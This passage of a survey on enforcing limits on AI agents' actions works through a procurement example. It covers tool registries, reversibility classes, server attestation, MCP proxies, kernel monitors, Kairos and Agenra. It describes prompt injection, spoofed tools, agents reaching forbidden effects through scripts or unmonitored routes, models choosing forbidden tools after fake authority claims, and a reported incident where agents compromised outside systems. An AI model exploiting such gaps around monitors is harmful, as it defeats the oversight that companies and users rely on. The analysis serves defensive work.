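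*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor outside the agent and describes each action by what crosses the boundary: the direction, the outside object and the content. A tool call and a homemade script that send the same data to the same place get the same kind of description, so an agent cannot escape a check by renaming a tool. For payments, though, the monitor needs a record of the payment service's message format, instead of a record of tool names, to establish that a particular message means a charge of 480 dollars.

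### When a tool does more than its record shows

All of this assumes that the record is true. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, write the assumption as a condition:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

Here *a* is an action and *S* is the state of the agent and its surroundings when the action runs, including the tools installed at that moment. Req(*a*) is the set of effects the monitor has verified as the content of the request. Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects the action produces. The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the first set also belongs to the second, so the condition requires the tool to do nothing beyond what the monitor checked. The condition still holds if the tool does less, as when the bank declines the payment and there is no charge.

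The condition is the first link in a chain:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

*B* is the ceiling the user set in the grant, and *P* is the part of that authority currently in force. The monitor checks that the request lies within *P*, and the system keeps *P* within *B*. Zhang and Zhang use these steps to prove that no change in the agent can produce protected effects beyond users' ceilings. The proof also assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that delegated authority stays under the same ceilings, and that the agent cannot alter the monitor. If the first link fails, the company can lose money even when the monitor compares the request with the grant correctly.

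An update to an operation can make its registry record inaccurate. Suppose the maker of pay_vendor releases a version that adds a support plan to each renewal and bills 90 dollars for it as a separate charge. The agent makes the same call as last month, and the monitor, still using the old record, calculates a payment of 480 dollars and approves it. The company pays 570 dollars, 70 more than the grant allows.

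Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the damage has no upper limit. A user allows a coding agent to read a code repository, edit the source files and run tests. At that point, the agent has no tool that can reach the network. Someone then installs one, and the harness loads it without notifying the monitor. The agent runs the tests and directs the output to the new tool. The monitor approves the request because the grant allows local tests, but the call sends data out of the company. Each repetition sends more. Zhang and Zhang prove that this failure is possible but do not measure how often such changes occur in practice.

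One precaution is to tie each record to one version of the tool and refuse calls when the version changes. This works reasonably well for software on the company's own computers, where the monitor can check a hash of the program's code. It works less well for remote tools because, as Zhang and Zhang point out, an unchanged wrapper (the thin layer of code that the agent calls) may pass the request to a different remote program. A published list of tools and arguments can also stay the same while the tools behind it change. But many updates are harmless, so a monitor that rejects every change will often interrupt useful work.

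A stronger method is to limit the tool's effects from outside the tool. If the company gives pay_vendor a payment credential that works once, for this vendor and for at most 480 dollars, the bank will decline the support charge, whatever the new version does. The credential limits only the payment, so a new version could still commit the company to a longer contract. Other resources need other limits, such as a network filter for a program that should run only locally.

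No useful record can be written for some tools, such as one that runs any command the agent writes, because it can do whatever the account running it can do. Zhang and Zhang note that nobody can calculate exactly which effects an agent can reach through such commands, because that would require solving the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding in general whether a program will ever stop. The monitor can only use a deliberately broad estimate, so it will refuse some harmless actions. For a procurement agent, the company would do better to leave such a tool out of the registry and provide a few narrow operations instead.

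### Whether the effect can be undone

The "Can it be undone?" field helps determine how much caution an action needs. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) provides five classes for this field. The table adds examples from the procurement agent's work.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading the current contract | Act |
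| R1 | The agent's principal can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private draft, with the old version saved | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Making a payment that only the vendor can refund | Ask each time |
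| R4 | Nobody can reverse or make up for it | Emailing the contract to an outsider | Never act without a person's authorisation |

R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only if someone saved the full earlier state, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A payment fails the second condition even if the company has a complete record of it, and a disclosure fails the third.

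These classes do not replace the grant, because a reversible action may still be outside the agent's authority and a principal may authorise an irreversible one. The suggested policy for R3 could also be stricter than the renewal needs, since the grant already fixes the vendor, seats, ceiling and number of payments.

#### Narrower rules for particular arguments

A tool may be harmless with some arguments and destructive with others, so a single class for each tool would be too crude. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a conservative base class that reflects its broadest effect. Rules for particular arguments can lower the class, and the first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class remains. A tool with no record counts as R4, unless the company trusts the descriptive hints that the tool's maker publishes.

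A rule that lowers a call's class has to recognise a specific safe form, because a call can be dangerous without containing an obviously dangerous word. In SQL, the standard language for databases, a query that reads data usually begins with SELECT, but a SELECT query can also call a function stored in the database, and that function may delete records. The rule therefore has to accept only particular simple queries and leave everything else in the tool's base class.

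The company can also lower an operation's class by guaranteeing a backup. Before the call, the software must confirm that the backup exists, and use the original class if it does not. A backup of a private file cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure, because restoring the file would not return the money or undo the disclosure.

#### What the registry's tests found

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Waghmare and Sufi rate 333 of the tools R0, 115 R4 and the rest in between. They still describe these ratings as drafts. Their software gave the expected result in all 738 checks of the argument rules. But they derived the expected results from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are correct.

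In a review of the registry's ratings, Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. A single reviewer who has seen suggested answers cannot establish how accurate the registry is, but disagreement on about half the sample suggests that classifying a tool takes more judgement than the definitions imply. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

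Tests on real software also found a mistaken record. The registry rates a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, as R1 because a reset can undo it. In ordinary cases, the reset restored everything the study measured. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. The R1 rating therefore needs a condition about the state in which the commit runs.

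Undoing an agent's change can erase edits that others made after it. In one experiment, a second writer changed a different paragraph after the agent had edited the file. Restoring the whole file from a backup erased the second writer's work every time. Merging the versions paragraph by paragraph preserved it, but when the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the program had to leave the conflict for someone to settle.

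Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A version of their check that also tracks what the agent has read would have stopped for approval at all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web page requests as a possible way to leak data. The check would also have asked for approval 1,904 times across 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simple rule. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a request for approval. These figures come from replaying old records, so they do not show what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

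### Which tool servers may connect

A registry record is also reliable only if the call reaches the tool that someone reviewed. Under MCP, a server supplies its own list of tools, and a typical harness offers the whole list to the model. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes how, when an agent uses several servers, a hostile server can offer a tool with the same name as a legitimate one. The harness may then send the hostile server calls meant for the legitimate tool.

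Metere's system, built for an agent product called Enclawed, requires a server to publish a short signed document with its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before using any of the server's tools, the harness checks the signature against a fixed list of trusted signers. It also checks that the signer is allowed to vouch for the claimed sensitivity level and that the level is high enough for the task. If the document names particular hosts, the harness checks that it came from one of them. If any check fails, the strict edition blocks the connection, while the open edition only gives a warning.

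For each server it admits, the company keeps a closed list of the tools its agent may call. Metere developed the system to connect an agent to Google's Gmail server, and the list for that server includes searching messages and creating drafts. If planted text leads the model to call a tool named "delete_everything", the harness blocks the call before contacting Google, even if the server offers that tool. The agent cannot call a server that has no entry in the registry.

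Metere used a small language model to attack both checks. It generated 27,025 different misleading tool names, using tricks such as extra spaces and look-alike letters, and 14,378 forged documents. The system rejected all of them, but the large counts make this result look stronger than it is, because the tool check accepts only exact matches and the model had no key to sign documents with. A smaller set of attacks was more informative because it revealed that an earlier version would accept a valid document presented by the wrong server, a flaw Metere then corrected. The system also refused an unlisted tool in a live test with Gmail.

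The signature identifies who vouches for a server but does not establish what its tools do. Metere states that the system does not protect against an admitted server that misuses its permitted tools or changes them later. The vendor's server could add the 90-dollar support charge, and its signed document would remain valid. Public servers, including Google's, do not yet publish such documents. For Gmail, the system relies on a locally signed description of the connection, so the company that installs it must decide whom to trust.

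### The cost of refusing unknown tools

A registry makes an agent less adaptable. If the vendor replaces pay_vendor with a new tool on the day the licences expire, the monitor will refuse the renewal until someone reviews the replacement, and the design team may lose access to its software. An agent that finds a cheaper or faster service during its work cannot use it immediately either. These delays follow from the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A company can shorten them by naming someone to review urgent requests, but a harness that automatically adds newly discovered tools to the registry would remove the protection.

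Someone also has to keep the records accurate. Waghmare and Sufi warn that records can become outdated when a tool or its installation changes. They used AI to help draft and audit their registry, and earlier audits led them to revise assumptions about database queries, disclosure and undoing changes. AI can save time here, but its suggestions need checking. In their later review, the AI recommended R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that names an output file.

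Omitting an effect from a record is more dangerous than wrongly including one. An omission can lead to a wrongful approval, which may go unnoticed, whereas people complain about wrongful refusals, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed. Reviewers should therefore include an effect when they are unsure.

How much work a registry takes depends on the agent. A procurement agent may need only about a dozen operations, which a finance team could review whenever they change. A general assistant with a web browser and hundreds of tools needs far more records, and many of them will have to be broad. Its owner will then face more refusals and approval requests, or have to accept that some effects go unchecked.

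## Where the monitor sits and which actions reach it

A registry and a grant can stop only the payments that reach the monitor. If the procurement agent can also run scripts, and one of them finds payment credentials on the same computer, the agent can pay without calling pay_vendor. Anderson required that the monitor always be invoked. Whether it is depends on where the company puts it, and there are four usual places.

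| Place | What the check can observe | What it misses | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Everything the model reads | Any call the model makes anyway | The model |
| Code inside the agent framework | The tool, its arguments and the work so far | What a command or script does once it is running | The agent program and its settings |
| A proxy in front of the tool servers | Calls to those servers, and their replies | Built-in tools, scripts and other connections | The proxy, its tool records and the service that identifies agents |
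| The operating-system or network boundary | File, process and network operations, whatever caused them | Much of what an operation means | The operating system or virtual machine, and the claim that no other way out exists |

Moving the check away from the model generally covers more routes, but it leaves the check with less information about each action.

### Instructions in the prompt

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule written into the prompt a "Pretty Please" policy, useful as guidance but not as enforcement. Products still often rely on such rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed policy designs and found that 5 of 14 policy layers in production systems depended on the model's compliance, which a prompt injection can subvert directly.

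Some rules can only go in the prompt. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as a request to explain a change before making it. The other 83% concerned something a computer can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file, but about three quarters of those depended on context missing from the rule itself. For example, "Run the full test suite" is much easier to put in a prompt than to turn into a check, because it means a different command in each project.

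### Code inside the agent framework

A check in the harness can use the task's history as well as the proposed call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records which messages, tool results and approvals influenced a proposed action. A rule could then treat an account number from the supplier file differently from one from an email, even if the two payment calls looked the same.

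This knowledge extends only to the tool's interface. According to *Kairos*, FORGE does not cover direct network connections or the effects of shell commands. A University of Vermont guide describes a similar division in the coding agent Claude Code, which can reach a file through its built-in reading and editing tools or through a command and the programs that the command starts. The application's permission rules govern the first route and an operating-system sandbox governs the second, so blocking a confidential file on one route does not automatically block it on the other.

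The company must also trust the agent program. If a script can edit the harness's settings, it may be able to turn the check off. Framework checks also usually need a modified harness, which rules out closed-source agents. *Kairos* points out that an update to the agent can invalidate the company's earlier assurance.

### A proxy in front of the tool servers

A proxy is a separate program that receives the agent's calls and passes them on to the tool servers. It can run on another machine, out of reach of the agent's scripts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a commercial gateway of this kind, as announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that the policy does not allow. AWS specifies that this applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway, so the customer must make sure that no traffic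 takes another route.

The proxy can also filter responses. In the design proposed by *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), it receives the complete response before the model does, so it can remove confidential parts and deliver the rest. The data owner sets the limit on what the agent may receive, and the agent's own policy can only tighten that limit.

#### The MCP proxy study

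In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared a proxy with instructions in the prompt. The study used 507 tool descriptions for real services, each tagged with a field such as payments or analytics, and 200 tasks designed to lead an agent from one field to use a tool from another. Some tasks asked for the forbidden operation outright, some only implied it, some claimed special authority, and the rest began with a harmless request that led to a forbidden one.

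Each model attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, it received between 71 and 182 tools from both fields and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a prompt that listed every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In the third, the proxy supplied only the permitted tools. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtering at the proxy |
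|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract describes the rates of 48% to 68% as violations of an explicit instruction, but the models had no such instruction when those rates were measured. The allowlist helped every model, but by very different amounts. Claims of authority were especially effective against Claude Haiku 4.5. In tasks that used them, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the allowlist. In one of these tasks, a supposed chief financial officer sent an analytics agent a message demanding an urgent refund of 5,000 dollars, and without guidance the model selected the refund tool.

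These rates probably overstate how often the models would break the rule in ordinary use, because Uppala required them to choose a tool every time. In a further test, he let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Haiku with the allowlist made no tool call for 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The requests differed from those in the earlier test, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some of Haiku's violations occurred because it could not decline.

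The zeros in the last column follow from the design. The agent presents a signed token containing its role, and the proxy returns only tools whose tags match that role, so a model that has to choose from this list can choose only permitted tools. If the model invents a forbidden name or copies one from planted text, the proxy checks the tag again when the call arrives and blocks it. The 200 tasks therefore barely tested the proxy, which would have scored zero on any tasks if the software worked and the tags were right.

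The zero also covers fewer cases than it might appear to. A tag permits a whole category of tools, so the procurement agent would receive pay_vendor and could use it to buy the 4,800-dollar annual plan. Checking the amount requires further rules, applied when the call arrives. Uppala also excludes a stolen signing key, malicious tool descriptions in the registry, and an agent that hands work to another with wider permissions. A script that contacts the payment service directly bypasses the proxy.

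The proxy added little delay. It processed requests to list the available tools in a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and 99% of them in less than about 4.4 milliseconds. The client waited a median of 2.8 milliseconds in total. Uppala measured this on one machine, without a real network, but even a much longer delay would be minor next to the half-second or more that a model usually takes to respond.

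Filtering had mixed effects on ordinary work. In 140 permitted tasks, Llama chose correctly more often with the proxy than with the allowlist (82.1% against 77.9%), while Qwen did so less often (48.6% against 60.7%). The proxy did not reject any permitted call, so the difference came from how the models chose among the tools available to them.

### The operating-system or network boundary

A monitor that runs beneath the agent's programs can keep checking a script after it starts. Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It tracks the agent and every program the agent starts, and applies rules when any of them runs a command, changes a file or opens a connection. An agent can add rules for itself but cannot weaken rules that someone with higher authority loaded before the agent started.

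Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with checks at the tool call, using 38 rules from real projects. For each rule they prepared two recordings of work that obeyed it and three of work that broke it. One violation was made directly through a tool call, one through a script and one through a file that seemed harmless to run. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. The three other systems (a language model judging each call, a set of text patterns, and a tool-level tracker of information flow) detected between 34% and 40%, and they handled almost none of the violations through harmless-looking files correctly. Two thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so the comparison shows what a monitor in each place can detect, not how often agents take indirect routes.

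The wording of a refusal also affected whether the agent complied. When ActPlane returned a bare error, it still detected 75% of the violations, but the agent complied in only 27 of the 114 cases. When the refusal explained the rule and how to satisfy it, the agent complied in 86. Explanations are valuable for rules such as "run the tests before committing", where the company wants the agent to do something, but a bare refusal is enough to block a forbidden payment.

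ActPlane slowed recorded agent work by 1.9% and a demanding compilation job by up to 8.4%. A rule that matches a program by name will miss another program that does the same thing, although ActPlane can still observe that program's network connections. ActPlane does not inspect file contents.

Network checks can also miss details of an action. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox describes a built-in proxy that checks the name of the host the agent tries to contact but does not decrypt the traffic. The proxy could restrict the agent to the payment service, but it could not distinguish a payment of 480 dollars from one of 4,800. For agents that operate a web browser, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recommends checking the HTTP messages between the browser and the website. These messages show what the agent is doing in terms a rule can use, whereas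 a rule about clicks and keystrokes would make little sense.

### Kairos: holding an effect before deciding

A monitor that must decide immediately, with limited information, will either refuse a lot of harmless work or let attacks through. *Kairos* lets the monitor wait, as well as allow or refuse an action. Its method has five steps.

1. The agent runs in a small virtual machine. Its only ways to reach the company's working files, the network and the user are three channels that pass through the monitor, which records whatever crosses them.
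2. For each outgoing effect, the monitor consults a policy written by the company. It refuses the effect if a rule forbids it. It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, came from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. It defers everything else.
3. The monitor holds a deferred effect back while the agent carries on. A change to a file goes into a copy that only the agent can see. An outgoing request waits, and the agent receives a stand-in response. If the agent needs the real response, as when it fetches a web page, the decision has to come first.
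4. Before a held effect becomes irreversible, a "decision oracle" releases or refuses it. This was a second language model in the tests, but it could be a person. The oracle considers the user's task, where the values came from and what the agent has done since. It cannot overturn a refusal by the policy.
5. If the oracle releases the effect, Kairos applies the change or sends the request. If not, Kairos discards it and tells the agent, which might otherwise rely on the stand-in response.

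Suppose the procurement agent copies new bank details from an email into a payment request, and the policy treats the account number as a value that determines where the money goes. The email is not a trusted source, so Kairos holds the request and gives the agent a placeholder for the receipt. If the agent then tries to email the vendor that it has paid, Kairos must first approve or refuse the held payment. If Kairos refuses it, the company loses nothing, because the money has not moved.

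*Kairos* guarantees that every effect passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before its release, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even for a hostile agent, provided that the agent has no channels besides the three and that the monitor and its host machine work correctly. The exception is the agent's traffic to its model provider, which Kairos always lets through on the assumption that the provider is not helping the attacker. A mistake by the oracle does not break the guarantees, but it may release a harmful effect.

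#### What the tests found

The tests used three sets of tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo is the standard one, AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its text over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark and agent | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, undefended | Harmless tasks completed, with Kairos |
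|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Another defence, CaMeL, had a lower attack success rate on AgentDojo, at 0.2%, but completed only 38% of the harmless tasks. When Kairos refused every effect that it would normally defer, it completed 42.7% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, about half as many as usual, and the attack rate did not measurably improve. So the policy provided nearly all the protection, and waiting for the oracle's decision let Kairos complete the harmless tasks that it would otherwise have failed.

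Oracle calls increased the use of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 17.7% on harmless AgentDojo runs and 33.6% under attack. On AgentDyn, the defended agent completed 37.1% of user tasks during an attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, because later steps often needed the result of a held effect. The boundary itself added only about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

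However, the attack results do not test that boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter converted each simulated call into an event for the monitor that included the tool's name and arguments. At a real boundary, Kairos would have only files and network messages to work from and might have to defer more often. Each configuration also ran only once, with models that are now old.

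The main limit *Kairos* reports is that it cannot follow a value through the model. It compares what the agent reads with what the agent sends, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. If the agent rewrites a trusted value, Kairos no longer recognises it and defers a legitimate action, which is inconvenient but safe. If the agent encodes a secret before sending it, Kairos may treat the secret as public and release it. The authorisation tests therefore assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise values. An agent that disguises them still cannot bypass the monitor, but it may get approval for something the company would refuse. A value supplied by an attacker also passes if it matches a trusted one.

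### When every route is covered

Kairos covers every route by leaving the agent only three channels. A company that cannot isolate its agent so thoroughly has to find the routes and deal with each one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, define when it has finished:

Closed(*a*) ⇔ for every available path π, if π ∼ *a*, then Governed(π, *a*) or Denied(π)

Here *a* is an action the company wants to control, and π is any path by which the agent could act. The expression π ∼ *a* means that the path can produce an effect equivalent to that of *a*. The set of routes is closed if each such path either goes through the same authorisation as *a* or is blocked.

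For the software renewal, the agent may be able to pay through pay_vendor, a browser with a saved company card, a script with payment credentials, or a request to another agent that can buy things. Even a perfect check on pay_vendor does not stop the agent from using the other paths. The company can remove the card and the credentials instead of monitoring their use. It also has to decide which purchases count as equivalent to the renewal. Buying the same seats through a reseller involves a different payee, but most companies would want to control that too.

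Li and colleagues built SpecHarness, which turns an agent's written instructions into requirements and accepts a task as finished only when independent checks confirm that they have been met. To see where it could also prevent forbidden actions, they mapped the tools, wrappers and subprocesses that the agent could use and ran 1,628 stress cases. Eleven cases revealed a way around the check. Four involved subprocesses, three involved file paths, and four involved alternative or fallback routes. Li and colleagues then withdrew their claim that SpecHarness prevents forbidden actions on the affected routes.

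Only 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements (44%) concerned actions with closed routes. SpecHarness checks the other 140 after the agent has acted, in an isolated workspace. That is good enough for a draft file but would be too late for a payment. The claim that nothing can bypass the check depends on the map being complete, and it does not cover undeclared external channels or faults in the trusted components.

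SpecHarness improved the agents' work. Across seven models and 87 tasks, the average share that passed the official tests rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share accepted as complete despite failing them fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. The system also gave the agents feedback and chances to repair their work, so these gains cannot be credited solely to closing routes around the monitor.

An incident in July 2026 shows how an indirect route can defeat a strict boundary. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards off, agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces the failure to a shared service that the agents were allowed to fetch software packages through. OpenAI had restricted direct connections to the internet, but this service could make outside requests on the agents'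 behalf. In the terms of Li and colleagues, OpenAI denied the direct path but neither checked nor blocked an equivalent one. The service also stored data that separate runs could read and write, so agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate.

The paper argues that this incident resulted from a failure to check every route and does not prove that containment is impossible. That seems right about this incident, but it also shows that a claim of closure is only justified if the map includes everything that permitted services can do for the agent, which is a great deal when one of them is a large general-purpose service.

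Payments are easier to force through the proxy than most actions, because they need credentials. The company can keep the payment credentials in the proxy and have the network boundary block every other connection to a payment service. The proxy can then compare the vendor and amount with the grant, and the boundary only has to check where each connection goes. Disclosures are much harder to control, since almost any permitted connection can carry information out.

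## How the monitor decides on a single call

*Agenra* specifies the monitor's decision on a call, such as a proposed payment, as a fixed series of checks with three possible outcomes: allow, deny and pause. Neither a denied call nor a paused one runs, but a rule would allow the paused call once someone meets a stated requirement.

The application installs the rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change them. In Agenra's notation, the manager's grant for the software renewal might look like this:

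```
payment.charge(@vendor) {
  args: [payee, amount, seats, month, memo]
  quota: 1
  where: { seats: in(40), amount: range(1, 500) }
}
```

The first line permits a charge to the vendor. "@vendor" is a placeholder, or slot, and the rules let only a particular lookup in the company's contract file fill it. Until the agent runs that lookup, the slot is empty and the permission covers no payment. If a later lookup returns a different vendor, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task. The remaining lines list the arguments the call may contain, limit the permission to one use, and fix the number of seats and the maximum amount.

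### The checks in order

Suppose the agent looks up the contract, finds supplier 2071, and proposes to pay 480 dollars for 40 seats in October. The monitor checks the call as follows.

1. The call must be well formed, and the agent must have permission for its effects. The monitor rejects missing or undeclared arguments, then looks for a permission that matches each effect and has a use left. The vendor, seats and amount match the grant, which is still unused. The monitor also confirms that this agent may use pay_vendor.
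2. No rule may forbid sending this data to this destination. Agenra gives each value a sensitivity level, and a call that combines several values takes the highest level among them. The company forbids confidential data in payments, but the supplier number and price are less sensitive than that.
3. At least one rule must allow the data to go there. The company has a rule that lets ordinary internal data go to the payment service.
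4. If every such rule still awaits a requirement, the monitor pauses the call. Suppose the company's rule applies only after the accounts team opens the October budget, which it has done.
5. Certain arguments must have the right origin. The company requires the supplier number to come from the contract lookup, and it does.
6. Some operations accept only values that have passed an approval step. The company has no such rule for renewals.
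7. The agent's earlier actions must satisfy any rules about history. The company requires the agent to count the seats in use after reading the contract and before paying, and the agent has done so.

The monitor therefore allows the renewal. This trace covers only the charge, but the renewed licences and the memo are also effects, and each needs its own permission.

The annual plan has the same vendor and number of seats, but its price of 4,800 dollars is outside the permitted range. No permission matches, so the monitor denies the call at the first check. The 960-dollar saving does not affect the decision, because no check uses it. If the agent tried to pay in ten instalments of 480 dollars, each would be within the range, but the permission can be used only once, so the monitor would deny the second.

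Small changes to the renewal lead to different outcomes:

| Proposed call | What the monitor finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The 480-dollar renewal | Every check passes | Allow |
| The 4,800-dollar annual plan | The amount is above 500 | Deny |
| The renewal again, after a lost receipt | The permission has no uses left | Deny |
| The renewal, before the October budget opens | The rule awaits a requirement | Pause |
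| The renewal, with the same supplier number copied from an email | The number has the wrong origin | Deny |

The monitor denies the payment for the annual plan instead of pausing it because meeting a requirement could not bring 4,800 dollars into the permitted range. If the manager wants the plan, the application has to install a permission that covers it. Agenra also lets a reviewer approve one exact call, but this approval is an additional condition and does not replace the other checks, so the payment would fail the first check even if the manager approved it.

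The monitor may still refuse a paused call after its outstanding requirements are met, because it checks those requirements before it checks origins, approved values and history. For example, the accounts team could open the October budget for a payment that the monitor then refuses because the supplier number came from an email.

### Two lists of permissions

Agenra allows an effect only if two separate lists both permit it. One holds the user's permissions, here the manager's grant. The other is the application's ceiling, which limits what the agent may do for any user. The monitor counts uses separately on each list, so if the manager permits two payments and the ceiling permits one, the agent can make only one.

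Suppose the finance team sets a ceiling of 2,000 dollars per payment. The renewal passes both lists. If the manager had mistyped her limit as 5,000 dollars, her list would allow the annual plan, but the ceiling would block it. The ceiling does not authorise payments by itself, so the agent cannot spend 1,500 dollars when the manager has permitted only 500.

When a call has several effects, the monitor reserves a use for each one on both lists. If any effect lacks permission, the monitor cancels all the reservations and denies the whole call, so a denied call uses up nothing.

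The ceiling protects against mistakes in the grant only if someone writes it independently. Agenra lets an application copy the user's list by writing "same", as its main example does, but any mistake in that list then appears in both.

### Counting a payment before it happens

After allowing a call, the monitor counts the use before running the tool. If the tool fails, the use stays counted, because a call that seems to have failed may still have taken effect, as with the renewal whose receipt went missing. If the monitor restored the use, the agent could pay a second time. Counting first also matters when an agent can make several calls at once, because the monitor might otherwise treat the permission as unused and allow a second call while the first is still running.

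*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its monitor records each allowed call before the tool runs and later adds whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. If the outcome is unknown, the call still counts as a use and the system does not retry it automatically.

Under this rule, if the bank declines the renewal and no money moves, the agent has still used its only permission, and the design team has to wait for a new one. For a payment, that delay is usually better than paying twice. Where a mistake does little harm, restoring the permission after a failure may be more sensible. *Agenra* notes that Dyad, an open-source program for building apps with AI, refunds a user's free-message quota when a message fails.

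### How a broader permission can block work

When several permissions match an effect, Agenra applies the first one on the list that still has a use left, so changing one permission can affect later calls.

Suppose the list permits one payment to a printer supplier, followed by one to the software vendor. Someone then broadens the first permission to cover either payee. If the agent pays the software vendor first, the monitor counts this against the broadened permission. The monitor will then block the printer payment that the company wanted and allow an unwanted second payment to the software vendor.

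A better rule for choosing between permissions cannot always prevent this. For example, one permission might cover a single payment to A or B, and another a single payment to A or C. If the agent pays A, the monitor has to count the payment against one of the two permissions. Using the first makes a later payment to B fail, and using the second makes a later payment to C fail. The monitor has to choose without information about which payment the agent will need later. *Agenra* credits this result to Barth and Mitchell, who found it in licences for digital media in 2006.

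Agenra checks changes to the permissions before the application installs them. It tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old permissions allowed will still work under the new ones. On 51 changes written for the test, it certified all 21 that kept every such sequence and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change may still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of permitted payments from one to two keeps every old sequence but allows an extra payment.

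### What the proofs establish and what they assume

Agenra's core is a program in Lean, a language in which people can also write mathematical proofs and have a computer check them. Some of the proofs concern the code that makes the decisions, and others concern a model of it. Under their assumptions, they hold for every possible sequence of calls, including those that nobody has tested. They establish that:

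- whenever the monitor allows a call, both lists cover every effect and no permission exceeds its number of uses
- an argument with an origin rule comes from the required operation
- the value in a slot comes from the designated lookup
- an approval for an exact call covers at most one attempt, even if the tool fails

This partly meets Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the monitor completely. But Agenra also depends on Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to the Lean core and runs the tools, and there is no proof that this code is correct. Agenra does not isolate the monitor from arbitrary Python code in the same process, so an agent that can run scripts there might be able to tamper with it.

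The proofs also assume that tools have only their declared effects, so they don't protect against an update like the one that added a 90-dollar support charge. *Agenra* demonstrates a similar failure with a tool that deletes several items but declares fewer. The contract file must also name the right vendor, because the monitor will act on wrong information from a trusted source. The monitor must also handle calls one at a time.

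The policy must also be complete, and one of Agenra's was not. Agenra's main test task was to extract the public parts of a private report and send them to a person named Alice. The original policy required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the extraction step. When the researchers replayed recorded calls, the policy allowed five whose text came from another source, while a guard written by hand for the task refused all five. The proofs could not reveal the missing requirement because the monitor had enforced the policy correctly. The researchers fixed the policy by adding a rule about where the text came from.

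### Tests with live agents

The researchers tested two models, Qwen and Hermes, on the report task with no guard, with the handwritten guard and with Agenra. In each setup, each model made five runs without an attack and 20 with fixed attacks designed to make it send the private report.

Without a guard, Qwen sent the private report in 15 of the 20 attacks and Hermes in one. With either guard, neither model sent it. Both models completed all five runs without an attack, with or without a guard. Under attack, Qwen completed the task in 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20. These figures were the same with or without a guard, so the attacks caused the drop and the guards did not add to it. In a further 15 attempts, the attacker adapted to what Hermes did. Agenra blocked six sends, but blocking a harmful call does not return a model to its task, and Hermes completed the task in none of these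 attempts.

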